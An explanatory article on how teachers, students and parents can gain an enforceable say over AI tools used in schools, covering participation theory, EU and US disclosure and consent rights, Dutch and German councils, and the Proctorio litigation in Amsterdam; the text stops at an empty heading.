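# How teachers, students and other affected people gain an enforceable say over deployed AI

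## What an enforceable say is and who can change a deployed AI system

Schools and universities use artificial intelligence (AI) to score essays, sort applications, flag suspected cheating and tutor students. Usually a company builds the system and an administrator buys it, without involving the teachers who work with it or the students who get its results. Most of these teachers and students can complain, but fewer have an *enforceable say*. This is the power to demand a change and get a response or the change itself, because a court, a regulator or another body can compel someone to provide it.

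In an invented but ordinary case, a school district buys a tool that scores student essays. The software compares each essay with a scoring guide and returns a mark from 1 to 6 with a few lines of comment. The teacher may overrule the mark, but she has 140 essays to get through and usually doesn't. The company that sells the tool rents the language model inside it from a larger AI company.

Both companies are *developers*, organisations that build an AI model or product. The district is the *deployer*, the organisation that puts the system to use. The student and the teacher are *affected parties*, people who work with the system or receive its judgements but neither built it nor decided to deploy it. (Parents mostly act on a child's behalf.) *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader term, "legitimate stakeholders", which includes even groups whose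 stake is an institutional role or a duty to account for the system. That would include the district superintendent. The narrower term is more useful here because the superintendent already has the power to decide.

### Four levels of control

Suppose the tool gives low marks to good essays by students who are still learning English. Someone could fix that in at least four places, and a different party controls each one.

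| Level | What could change in the essay scorer | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| The model | How the underlying language model reads and judges text; which version runs | The AI company that supplies the model |
| The product | The scoring instructions, the checks for bias, the student data it stores, what the teacher sees | The company that sells the tool |
| The school's settings | Which scoring guide applies, which classes use the tool, whether students see a mark before the teacher does | The district's technology staff, sometimes a principal or teacher |
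| The rules for use | Whether a mark may count toward a grade, whether a student can ask for a human reading, whether to use the tool at all | The school board and administrators, within the law and their contracts |

The fault may well lie with the AI company at the top of the table, while the people a student can reach are at the bottom. *Rethinking Education Governance in the Age of AI* (Pesek, 2026) describes this as a structural mismatch, in which a small number of firms control the models, data and computing power centrally while the effects are felt in classrooms. Changes made at the top also affect the levels below. If the AI company updates its model in October, marks can shift across the district even though nobody there has changed a setting.

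A district can switch the tool off for some classes, or forbid teachers to count its marks, without asking either company. This gives the least technical level the most drastic remedy. But the district can't retrain the model, and for repairs higher up it depends on what its contract obliges the vendor to do. The vendor in turn depends on its own supplier.

### Being heard, being consulted, consenting and deciding

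Officials often use the word "participation" for very different amounts of power. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) is still the standard account of the differences. Its examples come from American anti-poverty and urban renewal programmes, but Arnstein thought universities and public schools would have illustrated it just as well.

Arnstein's ladder has eight rungs, ordered by how far citizens determine the end product. On the lowest two, manipulation and therapy, officials stage participation to "educate" or "cure" the participants. She called the next three rungs (informing, consultation and placation) tokenism, because people receive information, give opinions or sit on boards as advisers, but the powerholders keep the right to decide. Citizens gain real power at the sixth rung, partnership, where they negotiate with powerholders and neither side can change the ground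 rules alone. At the seventh, delegated power, they have the dominant say over a particular plan, and at the eighth, citizen control, they run the programme.

For the essay scorer, four positions on that scale matter most. A parent who gets three minutes at a school board meeting is *heard*. Teachers have a *consultation right* if the district must ask for their views before it renews the tool, but they cannot block the renewal. They have a *consent right* if the district cannot lawfully renew the tool without their agreement or a ruling that replaces it. They *decide* if the vote on the tool is theirs. The step from consultation to consent is the large one, because until then the district can renew the tool over teachers' objections.

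Two of Arnstein's cases illustrate this step. In New Haven, Connecticut, officials called 300 residents to a meeting about a grant proposal they had not helped write, then asked for a show of hands on whether they favoured a health clinic. In Philadelphia, a residents' organisation won five of the eleven seats on the policy committee and more than $20,000 a month, which paid for its own organisers and planners. The city's planning agency could not send a plan to the city council until the organisation had reviewed it and the two had negotiated any differences.

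Consultation sometimes works. Planners in Denver had assumed that residents overcharged by local shopkeepers needed lessons in shopping. The residents explained that those shopkeepers also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the planners agreed to set up credit institutions instead. But the residents would have had no recourse if the planners had ignored them. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) argue for a "Right to AI" in *Position*. They adapt the ladder to AI and conclude from earlier research that, in ordinary practice, users reach the informing or consultation rung at best.

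Arnstein admitted that the ladder is a simplification. Real programmes might need 150 rungs, and neither the powerful nor the powerless form a single bloc. A teacher may love a scorer that saves her from working weekends while her students hate it, so a seat for "the school community" doesn't settle which of them it represents. It may also be unclear what happens if a powerholder breaks the agreement. Philadelphia's council kept a final veto under federal law, and residents relied on their own political strength to resist it. In Richmond, California, the council agreed that citizens could override its veto, but the terms were ambiguous and nobody had tested them.

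### Answering to a forum

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an *actor* and a *forum*. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Forums include courts, auditors, parliaments and professional tribunals.

The district is accountable in this sense for the October drop in marks if a teacher can bring the matter before an arbitrator who may demand the scoring records and order a correction. A page from the superintendent about the district's commitment to responsible AI doesn't provide that accountability, because she chooses what to put on it and no particular person or body gets to question her. Bovens excludes transparency on its own for the same reason. Published information may be a precondition for accountability,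 but it doesn't necessarily lead to scrutiny by any forum.

He also separated accountability from participation. Consultation gathers people's views before a decision, whereas accountability requires an actor to account for its conduct afterwards. A deployed AI system needs both, arguably more than a building or a bus route does, because it keeps changing. A right to consent to the purchase in June doesn't apply to a new model version in October unless it also covers updates.

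Two of Bovens's observations apply to school software. The first is the "problem of many hands", in which outsiders struggle to work out who contributed what to a decision that many people handled. The district can blame the vendor for a bad mark, the vendor can blame the model, and all of them can point to the teacher who could have overruled it. Courts and regulators often get round this by holding the whole organisation to account. In the example, the student would proceed against the district, which would then have to recover from its suppliers. Bovens also doubted that all panels of citizens and clients amount to full accountability, because they often have no way to judge or impose sanctions.

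### Five questions to ask of any route

Arnstein's ladder measures how much power people have over a decision, and Bovens's definition describes what makes a powerful body answer for its decisions. The five questions below combine the two into a working test. It is not an established standard, and neither Arnstein nor Bovens proposed it.

1. **Can the person find out about the system?** A student who thinks that her teacher wrote the comments has nothing to object to.
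2. **Is the person entitled to object?** Lawyers call this *standing*, the entitlement to bring a complaint or claim before a particular body. A parent may have it where a teacher does not, or the reverse.
3. **Must someone answer?** A school board that can let an objection lie has heard it and no more.
4. **Can the remedy change the system, or only one outcome?** A *remedy* is what a successful complaint yields. It may be one corrected grade, or an order to stop using the tool.
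5. **Who can compel compliance?** If the district loses and does nothing, some other body has to be able to make it act.

The fourth question comes from the table of levels rather than from either source. In 2020 the International Baccalaureate Organization, which runs a school-leaving diploma taken worldwide, cancelled its exams because of COVID-19 and used an algorithm to help grade about 170,000 students. Many got lower marks than their teachers had expected. Wang (2024), in *Algorithmic decisions in education governance*, recounts that the organisation responded to the outcry by offering its standard appeals process or a November retake, both for a fee, and did not disclose exactly how the algorithm worked. Either remedy could raise a student's grade, but neither required the organisation to change its grading method.

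By the same test, a right to have a teacher re-mark one essay can be enforceable and still leave the scorer unchanged for everyone else. A parent who speaks for three minutes at a board meeting may ask for anything, including an end to the tool, but the board has no duty to answer or act.

### Formal and informal authority

The power behind a demand can be formal or informal. Formal power rests on law, a contract or an institution's own rules, as with a voting seat on a school participation council or a union's agreement with an AI company. Informal power rests on publicity, refusal to use a system, or the harm a dispute can do to a reputation. Bovens allows for both formal consequences, such as fines, disciplinary measures and civil remedies, and informal ones, such as having to explain oneself in front of television cameras. He also notes that ombudsmen, public officials who investigate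 complaints, often cannot impose sanctions but can still be very effective at securing redress.

People often gain an enforceable say through informal pressure, but the pressure alone doesn't give them one, because the district can decide to wait out the bad press. Philadelphia's residents got their negotiating rights after a community spokesman threatened a protest against the city's grant application. The city gave them a couple of weeks to review it, they added a section on citizen participation, and the city submitted their wording unchanged. Of the first seventy-five cities in Model Cities, a federal programme for rebuilding poor neighbourhoods, Arnstein counted only about fifteen that had come to share significant power with residents. In all but one of those, angry citizens had forced the city to do so.

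### The law in outline

Two laws matter most in the European Union. The first, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since 2018 and governs personal data, including a named student's essay and mark. It gives people the right to see and correct their data and, in some circumstances, to object to its use. It also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. National data protection authorities enforce it.

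The AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates AI systems by the risk they pose. It bans a few practices outright, including, since February 2025, emotion recognition in schools and workplaces. It classes a second group of uses as "high-risk". Developers of these systems must manage risks, document how the system works and make human oversight possible, and deployers also have duties. The European Commission's official outline, *AI Act*, gives exam scoring as an example of a high-risk use. The essay tool would very probably qualify where its marks count, even if the teacher can overrule it. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reads the Commission's draft guidelines of 2026 as treating human involvement as a requirement for high-risk systems, not a reason to exclude a system from the category. The Act leaves people's rights under the GDPR largely unchanged, as the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's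 *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but the bodies writing the technical standards missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service has since updated, gives the missing standards as one reason for the delay. Amendments in force since 27 July 2026 set new dates, which appear in the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database:

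- From 2 December 2027 the duties apply to high-risk systems in education.
- A system already on the market or in use before that date comes under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards.
- For systems intended for public authorities, developers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Under that wording, a state school that installs the scorer in 2026 might not get the full protections until the summer of 2030, and an unchanged product meant only for private schools could remain exempt permanently. Under the amendments, the EU's AI Office also supervises companies that make both the model and the product, while national authorities continue to supervise tools built on a rented model, like the one in the example.

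The United States has no single counterpart to either law. Federal statutes cover matters such as student records and discrimination, and each state has its own education code. Wang counts more than 13,000 local districts that interpret and apply these laws, so two students a few miles apart can face the same scorer under different rules.

### The case against, and the reply

One objection to giving affected parties a power of their own is that anyone who dislikes the essay scorer can already vote for a different school board. In most American districts voters elect the board, the board hires a superintendent, and her staff choose the software. Bovens describes political accountability as a chain like this, in which authority passes down and accounts pass back up. Daniel P. Moynihan made this kind of argument about city councils in the 1960s. Arnstein listed other arguments from opponents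 of community control: it costs more, splits up public services, clashes with merit systems and professionalism, and can bring forward opportunists no better than the officials they replace. Some of her own evidence supports these opponents. A 1968 federal staff study found that most Model Cities agencies were not working with groups that truly represented their neighbourhoods. A parents' committee on AI could easily be unrepresentative too, if it fills up with the parents who have free evenings.

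Adam Walinsky replied at the time by pointing to Bedford-Stuyvesant, a New York ghetto of 450,000 people in a city of eight million. It had one high school, received no urban renewal money in the programme's first fifteen years, and needed a lawsuit to get its first congressman, in 1968. An elected body can represent a whole city and still neglect part of it for decades. Schools add a further difficulty because most students are too young to vote and some teachers live in another district.

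Some decisions about AI also bypass the officials who answer to voters. When the AI company changes its model in October, no board member has voted on the change. Wang argues that private companies' algorithmic decisions are in effect policy decisions, with large public consequences and little oversight. Mushkani and colleagues go further, arguing that people affected by a decision should take part in it. They consider rights to an explanation or an appeal too narrow, because these mostly correct outputs and leave others to set the system's aims. They accept that technical oversight or legal accountability may limit participation where the stakes are high.

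The objection is strong for the rules for use, where an elected board may have debated the tool and voted for it. It is much weaker for the model and the product, because parents cannot vote out the people who chose those. An enforceable say can also leave the decision with the board, while requiring it to give reasons and letting an outsider rule on whether it followed its own policy. The board then loses only the option of not replying. An enforceable say does cost money. Arnstein thought that partnership worked best where a citizens' group could pay its leaders and hire its own technicians, and parents who want to dispute how a language model marks essays would need at least the technicians.

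## Finding out which AI systems are in use

People can't object to an AI system they don't know about. A union can't bargain over an essay scorer it has never heard of, parents can't ask the school board to drop it, and a regulator will want to know at least what it does and who runs it. Kelly Clancy, a mother of three in New York City, learned about AI-powered reading assessments from her fourth-grade son, who told her they were replacing the physical books in his classroom. Keierleber reports in *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools* that Clancy later joined other parents in demanding a halt to AI in the city's classrooms.

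The district may not have a full list of the AI systems it uses, so even an honest answer about them can be incomplete. *Educators, Parents Oppose an AI Intrusion into Public Schools* (McLennan, 2026) describes companies introducing AI products without first asking students and teachers to opt in, leaving them to opt out. If an update adds an AI tutor to a reading app the district bought years ago, there may be no purchase order or board vote for the tutor.

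### How much people know

The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Hand in Hand* draws on the nonprofit's nationally representative US surveys of 806 teachers and 1,018 parents from grades 6 to 12, and 1,030 students from grades 9 to 12, conducted between June and August 2025. Arnett (2026) points out in *Is Your School's Approach to AI Too Flexible?* that 86% of the students had used AI in the previous school year, but only 22% had received guidance on their school's AI policy. Government Technology reports that fewer than half of the teachers and students had received any AI training or information from their school.

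Some schools had no AI policy. *How This District Got Students, Teachers, Parents, and Leaders to Agree* (Klein, 2025) reports another national survey from the same summer, in which 45% of teachers, principals and district leaders said their school or district had no policy. It doesn't give the sample size. When Educators for Excellence (2025), a teachers' organisation, surveyed only teachers, more than a quarter said their school had no policy, and less than a quarter said its policy was very clear. The two surveys asked different groups, but some of the gap may come from staff not knowing whether a policy exists. In May 2026, *AI's education explosion leaves teachers in the dark* (Axios, 2026) reported a Gallup and Walton Family Foundation study in which most teachers had no guidance on using AI to grade or comment on assignments.

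Recent figures on consultation are scarcer. In an earlier survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, 72% of teachers said their school had asked for their input on students' use of generative AI, and 80% reported formal training on the rules. The training figure is so far from the 2025 result that question wording probably explains much of the difference. The 2025 survey also found a link between how often parents used AI and whether their child's school had asked for their input. If schools mostly hear from parents who already use AI, the views they collect will be skewed.

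A district can consult thoroughly if it wants to. Cajon Valley, a Californian district with 18,000 students, spent ten weeks drafting its policy with students, teachers and school leaders, and the parent-teacher association and employee union cooperated. But all these figures concern AI policies rather than the systems in use. A teacher could know her district's policy well and still not know that its plagiarism checker runs on a language model.

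### Requests that an institution must answer

A school or university must reply to four kinds of request. This section uses Massachusetts as its example of an American state; deadlines and exemptions differ in other states.

| Request | Who may make it | Time to answer | Common grounds for refusal | Where to appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public records (Massachusetts) | Anyone | 10 business days, with extensions | Privacy, trade secrets, unfinished policy advice | State Supervisor of Records, then the courts |
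| Union information (Massachusetts) | The union that represents the staff | A reasonable time | Irrelevance to the union's role, confidentiality, excessive work | State Department of Labor Relations |
| A student's records (US federal law) | Parents; the student from 18 or on entering college | 45 days | Not an education record; concerns another student | US Department of Education |
| One's own data (GDPR) | The person the data describes | One month, or three for complex requests | Excessive requests, other people's rights, trade secrets | Data protection authority or a court |

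Public records laws cover public schools and universities but usually not private ones, and they give access only to existing documents. A parent who asks whether an AI scoring tool treats English learners fairly may therefore get nothing. She will do better to ask for the contract, invoices, data privacy agreement and any test results the vendor supplied.

Which office she asks also matters. Koebler, in *ChatGPT (Department of Education)*, asked the Massachusetts education department for records about ChatGPT and cited the ten-day deadline. An official listed what colleagues had found, including links to a webinar and slides explaining ChatGPT, and asked whether he wanted any of it. The reply was helpful, but a state department is unlikely to know which AI systems each district uses, so a question about the essay scorer should go to the district.

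Vendors often want their contracts kept secret. In Massachusetts, the trade secrets exemption protects information that a company volunteers, under a promise of confidentiality, to help officials develop policy. It doesn't protect information that a company had to submit to get a public contract. That should include most of what a district holds about a scorer it has bought. Other states let vendors keep more information secret.

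A union can ask the employer questions as well as request documents. This right comes from the employer's *duty to bargain*, the legal obligation to negotiate before changing certain working conditions, because a union can't negotiate sensibly without facts that only the employer has. Most private employers in the United States have a similar duty under federal labour law. The questions must be relevant to the teachers' jobs. A union can readily ask how the scorer changes teachers' workload, but a question about students' marks needs some connection to that work.

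Some unions put disclosure requirements in their contracts so that they don't have to argue each time that the information they want is relevant. A toolkit from the American Federation of Teachers (AFT, 2026) quotes the Heartland Faculty Association's 2025 clause on an AI review committee. When the committee asks, the college must disclose vendor contracts, a tool's intended functions, its data collection protocols and its potential effects on faculty roles or student learning.

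### A worked example from Massachusetts

The Massachusetts Teachers Association's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and EdTech Campaign Toolkit*, from November 2026, includes a sample letter that a local union can send to its district to request information under chapter 150E, the state's bargaining law for public employees. In the letter, the union explains why the information is relevant before the district can dispute it. The union needs the information to represent its members in bargaining and in enforcing their contract, and specifically to analyse how AI and other educational technology affect their working conditions.

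Suppose the teachers' union in the district with the essay scorer sends this letter. Its first request is for any policy on the use of AI by employees and students. If the reply contains no rule on whether a machine's mark may count toward a grade, the union can propose one.

It then asks for a list of every AI program in use, plus any that the district has decided on but not yet started using. Including the planned programs matters because a union that hears about the scorer in June can still negotiate over it before September. By October, the union would be trying to undo something that 140 students and their teacher already depend on.

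The letter also asks what work each program does, what data it collects and which job titles do related work. The reply would show that the scorer does part of an English teacher's marking, which the union could use in a demand to bargain. The programs' names and version numbers would let teachers check whether October's drop in marks coincided with an update. The union should add its own question about changes to the underlying language model, because the AI company may replace the model while the vendor's version number stays the same.

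Other unions' templates fill some gaps. The model request from the American Federation of Government Employees (AFGE) also asks for start dates, rollout schedules and vendors. *Sample Requests for Information on Workplace Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2025), from the Communications Workers of America (CWA), tells unions to include the federal statutory definition of AI in their requests. Without a definition, an employer could classify a scoring tool as "analytics" and truthfully report that it uses no AI.

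### Asking for one's own data

Students can't use a union's right to information, but they can ask for information about themselves. In the United States, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act lets parents and older students inspect the education records that a school or its contractor keeps. These records should show a stored mark and its comments, but the Act doesn't require the school to explain how the software produced them. A student also can't sue under the Act if the school refuses to show the records.

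The GDPR goes further by requiring the organisation that decides how to use personal data, here the school, to tell people about that use without waiting for a request. Article 13 covers data the student hands over, such as her essay, and the school must inform her when it collects the data. Article 14 covers data from elsewhere, and the school must normally inform her within one month. The EU's Court of Justice has held that Article 14 includes data the organisation generates itself, which would seem to include a mark given by a machine. The student can also request a copy of her data under Article 15.

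All three articles guarantee "meaningful information about the logic involved" only for the fully automated decisions that the GDPR restricts. If a teacher really reviews each mark, the student can still get her own data but may not get information about the logic.

### Explanation against trade secrets

Where the right does apply, a vendor's most likely defence is that the scorer's workings are a trade secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered that defence in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, a dispute over credit scoring. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her a bad risk. Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company pleaded trade secrecy in court and lost in 2019, but gave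 her no further information. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that she already had enough information, even though that information described her credit as very good.

CK challenged the city's decision, and the Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what information the company had to give her. He said it had to give her at least her data, the mathematical formula and the value she had received for each factor. He also wanted it to provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The court asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR required.

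The Court of Justice held that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in terms she could understand. A formula alone or a description of every step would not meet that standard, but telling her how much different data would have changed the result might. The complexity of the system did not justify withholding an explanation.

The Court ruled that a company that believes the information is a protected trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. It also ruled that the GDPR does not allow Austria's law, which had, as a rule, denied access wherever it would compromise a trade secret.

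Where the right applies, "the vendor won't tell us" is not a lawful final answer about an essay scorer's mark. A good answer might be that the essay would have earned a 4 instead of a 3 if it had included evidence from the text. The judgment requires the real reason for the mark. It is easy to get a language model to produce a plausible reason, but much harder to show that this reason led to the mark. Getting the real reason may also take years. CK was still trying to enforce her 2019 victory when the Court of Justice ruled in February 2025, and the case then went back to Vienna.

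### Notices under the AI Act

The AI Act's high-risk duties, which start in December 2027 at the earliest, include two notices that people should get without having to ask. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the text of both.

Article 26(11) of the EU AI Act requires deployers to tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or assists in making decisions about them. Including systems that only assist helps students a great deal, because a school can't avoid giving notice by pointing to the teacher who signs off the mark. But under this provision deployers have to disclose only that they use the system, not how it works.

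Under Article 26(7), an employer that plans to use a high-risk system at the workplace must first inform workers' representatives and the affected workers that they "will be subject to" it. This clearly covers software that rates teachers' performance. The essay scorer judges students, so a school could argue that teachers only use it and that it doesn't have to notify them. Article 26(7) doesn't give anyone a right to be consulted, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 92* confirms that employers' existing duties to inform and consult workers still apply.

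### Impact assessments and registers

An *impact assessment* is a written study of a system's risks to people, which some laws require before the system is used. Article 35 of the GDPR requires one when a use of personal data is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights. Under Article 35(9), the organisation must seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives, but only "where appropriate" and in a way that still protects commercial interests, public interests and security. A school makes the first judgement about whether consultation is appropriate. EU guidelines ask it to record its reasons if it decides not to consult or goes against the views it hears. The GDPR doesn't require the school to publish the assessment, so those reasons are worth requesting.

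The AI Act adds a second study, on fundamental rights. European Commission's *Article 27* requires it of public bodies and of private entities that provide public services, and European Commission's *Recital 96* names education among those services. Before first using the scorer, a school would have to describe:

- how, how often and for how long it will use the tool;
- which groups the tool is likely to affect, and the specific risks to them;
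- who will oversee it, and what happens if the risks materialise, including how people can complain.

The school must send the results to the national market surveillance authority and update the study if it thinks something in it has changed. An unannounced model update in October might never trigger that. The article does not require schools to consult students or teachers; the recital only suggests that deployers could involve representatives of affected groups. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that, since July 2026, schools may reuse relevant parts of their data protection assessment. This saves work, but if that assessment was thin, its gaps could carry over into the new study.

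The public will be able to find some of this information in registers. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened voluntary online registers of city algorithms in 2020. Under Article 49 of the AI Act, developers must enter most high-risk systems in an EU database, and public authorities must register their own use of them. The authority's entry includes summaries of the fundamental rights study and any data protection assessment. Anyone will be able to look up a state school's scorer without filing a request. If the developer hasn't registered the scorer, Article 26(8) forbids the school to use it, so a parent who can't find it in the database may have grounds to stop its use. Private schools don't have to register their use, so their students will have to rely on the Article 26(11) notice and their own data requests.

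## Votes and vetoes inside schools and universities

When a district plans to renew an AI essay scorer, teachers may have a representative on a body that votes on the renewal. The vote's effect depends on what the administration may do after losing it. Some bodies can delay the renewal until an outsider rules on the dispute, while others can only advise, and the district may renew over their objections. The strongest bodies get their powers from a statute, so a school can't take those powers away after a vote it dislikes.

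### Dutch participation councils

The Dutch Participation in Schools Act of 2007 requires a participation council in every primary and secondary school. Arends (2024) explains who sits on it in the handbook *Zakboek Medezeggenschap Wms*. Staff hold half the seats. Parents hold the other half in primary schools and share it with pupils in secondary schools, so a secondary school council of twelve normally has six staff, three parents and three pupils. Each group elects its own members by secret written ballot. Members of the school board (the body legally responsible for the school, often a foundation or an association) can't join, and neither can a head who negotiates on the board's behalf.

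The council has three main powers over decisions:

| Power | Examples | What the board must do | If they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Curriculum, exam regulations, school rules, complaints procedure | Get the council's agreement first | The board may ask a national disputes committee for permission |
| Advice | Outline of the multi-year budget, appointing the head | Ask while the advice can still affect the decision | The council may challenge the decision before the committee |
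| Initiative | Anything that concerns the school | Meet the council if it wishes, then reply with reasons within three months | The council cannot appeal a refusal |

Some consent rights belong to only one group. Certain working conditions require the consent of staff representatives, the school guide requires parents' consent, and the student charter requires pupils' consent. The Act's separate lists of these rights also cover rules on handling personal data and, for staff, arrangements that can monitor their behaviour or performance.

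The Act lists the kinds of decision over which a council has power, so its power over an AI tool depends on what the board has to change to use it. If a Dutch school wanted the essay scorer's marks to count toward a grade, it would probably have to amend its exam regulations, which requires the council's consent. If it presented the scorer as a teacher's aid and left the regulations unchanged, the council would have to rely on another item on the list. Kennisnet's *Schoolafspraken generatieve AI*, guidance from the public organisation that supports Dutch schools with technology, advises schools to involve the council in good time because of its consent right.

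Where consent applies, a proposal goes through these steps:

1. The board sends the council its proposal in writing and points out that the council has a consent right.
2. The council answers within a reasonable period.
3. If the council refuses, the board cannot adopt the proposal. It has six weeks to ask the national committee for permission, and must show how it weighed the interests on each side.
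4. The committee hears the council. It then decides whether the council could reasonably refuse, and whether weighty circumstances justify the proposal anyway. Its permission replaces the council's consent.
5. Either side may appeal within a month to the Enterprise Chamber, a specialised part of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal.

The council can therefore lose, but only if the board brings the case. If the board does nothing after the council refuses, the proposal does not go ahead.

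If a board bypasses the council altogether, the council has six weeks to declare the decision void in writing. If nobody told the council about the decision, the six weeks start on the day it finds out. The council can also ask the committee to order the board to undo the decision's consequences. The committee's rulings bind both sides, and it can impose a penalty payment on a board that disobeys, which the council can enforce through a court. No court can make a council pay the costs of the proceedings, so parents can challenge a board without risking those costs.

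The advice right is also stronger than an ordinary consultation right. A board that departs from the council's advice must normally wait six weeks before acting. During that time the council can go to the committee, which asks whether the board could reasonably have reached its decision and can stop the board from carrying it out.

These powers work best before the board adopts a system. A council that approved the scorer two years ago and now regrets it has no new decision to refuse. It can use its right of initiative to propose dropping the tool, but the board may say no. The committee can then at most set a deadline for a properly reasoned answer, and only if the school's own participation rules allow it. An unannounced model update may also leave the council with nothing to refuse, because the board may never have made a decision about it.

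Councils also depend on the board for information. Mertens (2025) describes a school with 28 pupils whose council asked in July 2024 for the budget, the multi-year plan and the annual reports. The board did not provide them, and in February 2025 it confirmed that it intended to close the school that August. The council hired a legal adviser and took the matter to the committee, which ruled in its favour. The case did not involve AI, but a council that asks for a vendor's test results could meet the same refusal. Since August 2024 the Act has stated more explicitly that boards must give councils the information they reasonably need, on request and in time.

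Using these rights takes some skill. The foreword to *De juridische toegankelijkheid tot de LCG WMS* (Sperling, Niessen and Berkhout, 2024), a study of access to the disputes committee, describes the Act as detailed and complicated in places. Arends adds that some schools can hardly find candidates for the council, and that councils work better where the board values them. A council with an empty pupil seat still has its legal rights but may not notice when a software purchase involves one of them.

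### German staff councils

In Germany, public employees elect a staff council (*Personalrat*), in which students and parents have no part. Section 80 of the Federal Staff Representation Act gives the council *co-determination*, a form of consent right, over technical equipment intended to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The administrative courts apply this to any equipment capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer plans to do with it. Most teachers work for one of the sixteen states, which have their own similar laws with different wording and deadlines.

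The essay scorer assesses students, but an employer could also use it to monitor teachers if it logs how many essays each teacher gets through in an hour or how often they overrule it. A staff council could then claim a say over its introduction, and could agree on condition that nobody uses the logs to assess staff.

Under the federal Act, the head of the office asks for the staff council's consent. The council normally has ten working days to refuse in writing with reasons, and silence counts as consent. After a refusal, the dispute can go to the higher authority and the staff council at that level. If they can't agree either, it goes to a conciliation committee with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. The committee's ruling can replace the missing consent. The Federal Constitutional Court limited such procedures in 1995, in a case about Schleswig-Holstein's staff representation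 law. It held that officials answerable to parliament must keep the final say over decisions that substantially affect how the state performs its public duties.

This right protects staff from surveillance, so the council has no claim under it if the scorer marks English learners unfairly but records nothing about teachers. The Hamburg labour court applied the equivalent rule for private companies in January 2024 (case 24 BVGa 1/24). It refused a works council's request to stop employees from using ChatGPT because they used their own accounts through a web browser, where the employer could not see what they did. For the same reason, a staff council probably could not use this right to stop teachers from pasting essays into a private chatbot account.

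### The University of Amsterdam case

A separate statute for Dutch universities, the Higher Education and Research Act, gives student councils consent rights. In 2020 student councils at the University of Amsterdam tried to use them against Proctorio, a program that watches students while they take exams at home. Erasmus Magazine's *Court sides with University of Amsterdam on use of surveillance software* reports that Proctorio monitors the webcam, microphone, browser, mouse and keyboard. The university's manual told students that the program looked for behavior such as glancing away a lot, or typing much more or less than other students. If it found something irregular, a person would check the recording.

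The government closed university buildings from 16 March 2020. In April the Central Student Council advised against Proctorio, as Erasmus Magazine reported. On 11 May the university's executive board adopted it anyway, for the duration of the COVID-19 crisis and only for exams with no suitable alternative. The Central Student Council, a faculty student council and one student then asked a court for an interim order banning Proctorio until the councils had given any legally required consent and the university's use of student data had proved lawful.

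The Amsterdam District Court rejected the claim on 11 June 2020. It rejected the consent argument because the examination rules gave student councils no say over invigilation. It also found that the university could process the data because it needed to hold exams and prevent fraud as part of its public task.

The rules it relied on were written for exam halls. Lodder and Westerdijk (2020) note in *Nieuwe manier van tentamensurveillance* that the article on invigilation told examiners to appoint enough invigilators for a written exam and to keep students supervised throughout. They supported online proctoring under conditions and thought the court was right to allow it, but they would have expected specific rules for something so different.

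The students appealed, and the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled against them on 1 June 2021. Eskens (2021), in *Annotatie bij Hof Amsterdam 1 juni 2021*, reproduces much of the judgment with a critical note. The argument about consent ran as follows:

- **The students' case.** The faculty council had to consent to any change in the teaching and examination regulations. By law, those regulations must state whether exams are oral, written or in another form. The faculty's regulations left this to the study guide, and the students argued that by passing the matter down the university had taken away their consent right.
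- **The formal answer.** The university had not adopted or amended the regulations, so there was nothing for the council to consent to. The law also lets an examination committee depart from the usual form of exam in special cases, and the court counted the pandemic restrictions as one.
- **The answer in substance.** The court considered an online exam comparable to an ordinary written exam, where invigilation was already allowed and normal. Watching students online therefore did not require a change to the regulations either.

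Eskens thought the court equated the two kinds of exam too easily. In an exam hall, a person keeps a general eye on everyone, whereas software continuously records the webcam, microphone, screen and typing of a student in a private room at home. The university had conceded in its manual that being recorded "might feel strange".

She is persuasive on this point, which matters well beyond proctoring. If a new system counts as another way of doing something the rules already allow, a council's right of consent does not apply. A university that introduced the essay scorer could argue that examiners have always marked essays and that only the tool has changed. The ruling was provisional, though, and relied partly on the pandemic. The court remarked that the debate would be quite different once online exams were no longer needed.

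The students also lost on privacy, partly because they lacked evidence. They suggested strict time limits, an honour code, and open questions with a plagiarism check instead of multiple choice, but did not name an exam for which the university had chosen Proctorio when an alternative existed. They produced a screenshot in which the university asked for a scan of the whole room, but the court treated this as an isolated incident. Eskens agreed that several of their data protection arguments were weak. She was less impressed by the university's claim that it needed proctoring for courses that test whether students can reproduce knowledge, because she thought a university should have few such courses. The case also did not include the complaint that proctoring software disadvantages people of colour, which she thought might be among the strongest objections but even harder to prove in court.

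ASVA (2021), an Amsterdam student union, said the case's one gain was the executive board's promise to use proctoring only where there were no alternatives. But the board's May 2020 decision already included that condition, so the promise added little. ASVA doubted that the university was keeping the promise and asked for examination committees to explain why essays could not be used instead. It handed out nappies in protest, because leaving for the toilet could invalidate an exam.

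### The same software at Radboud University

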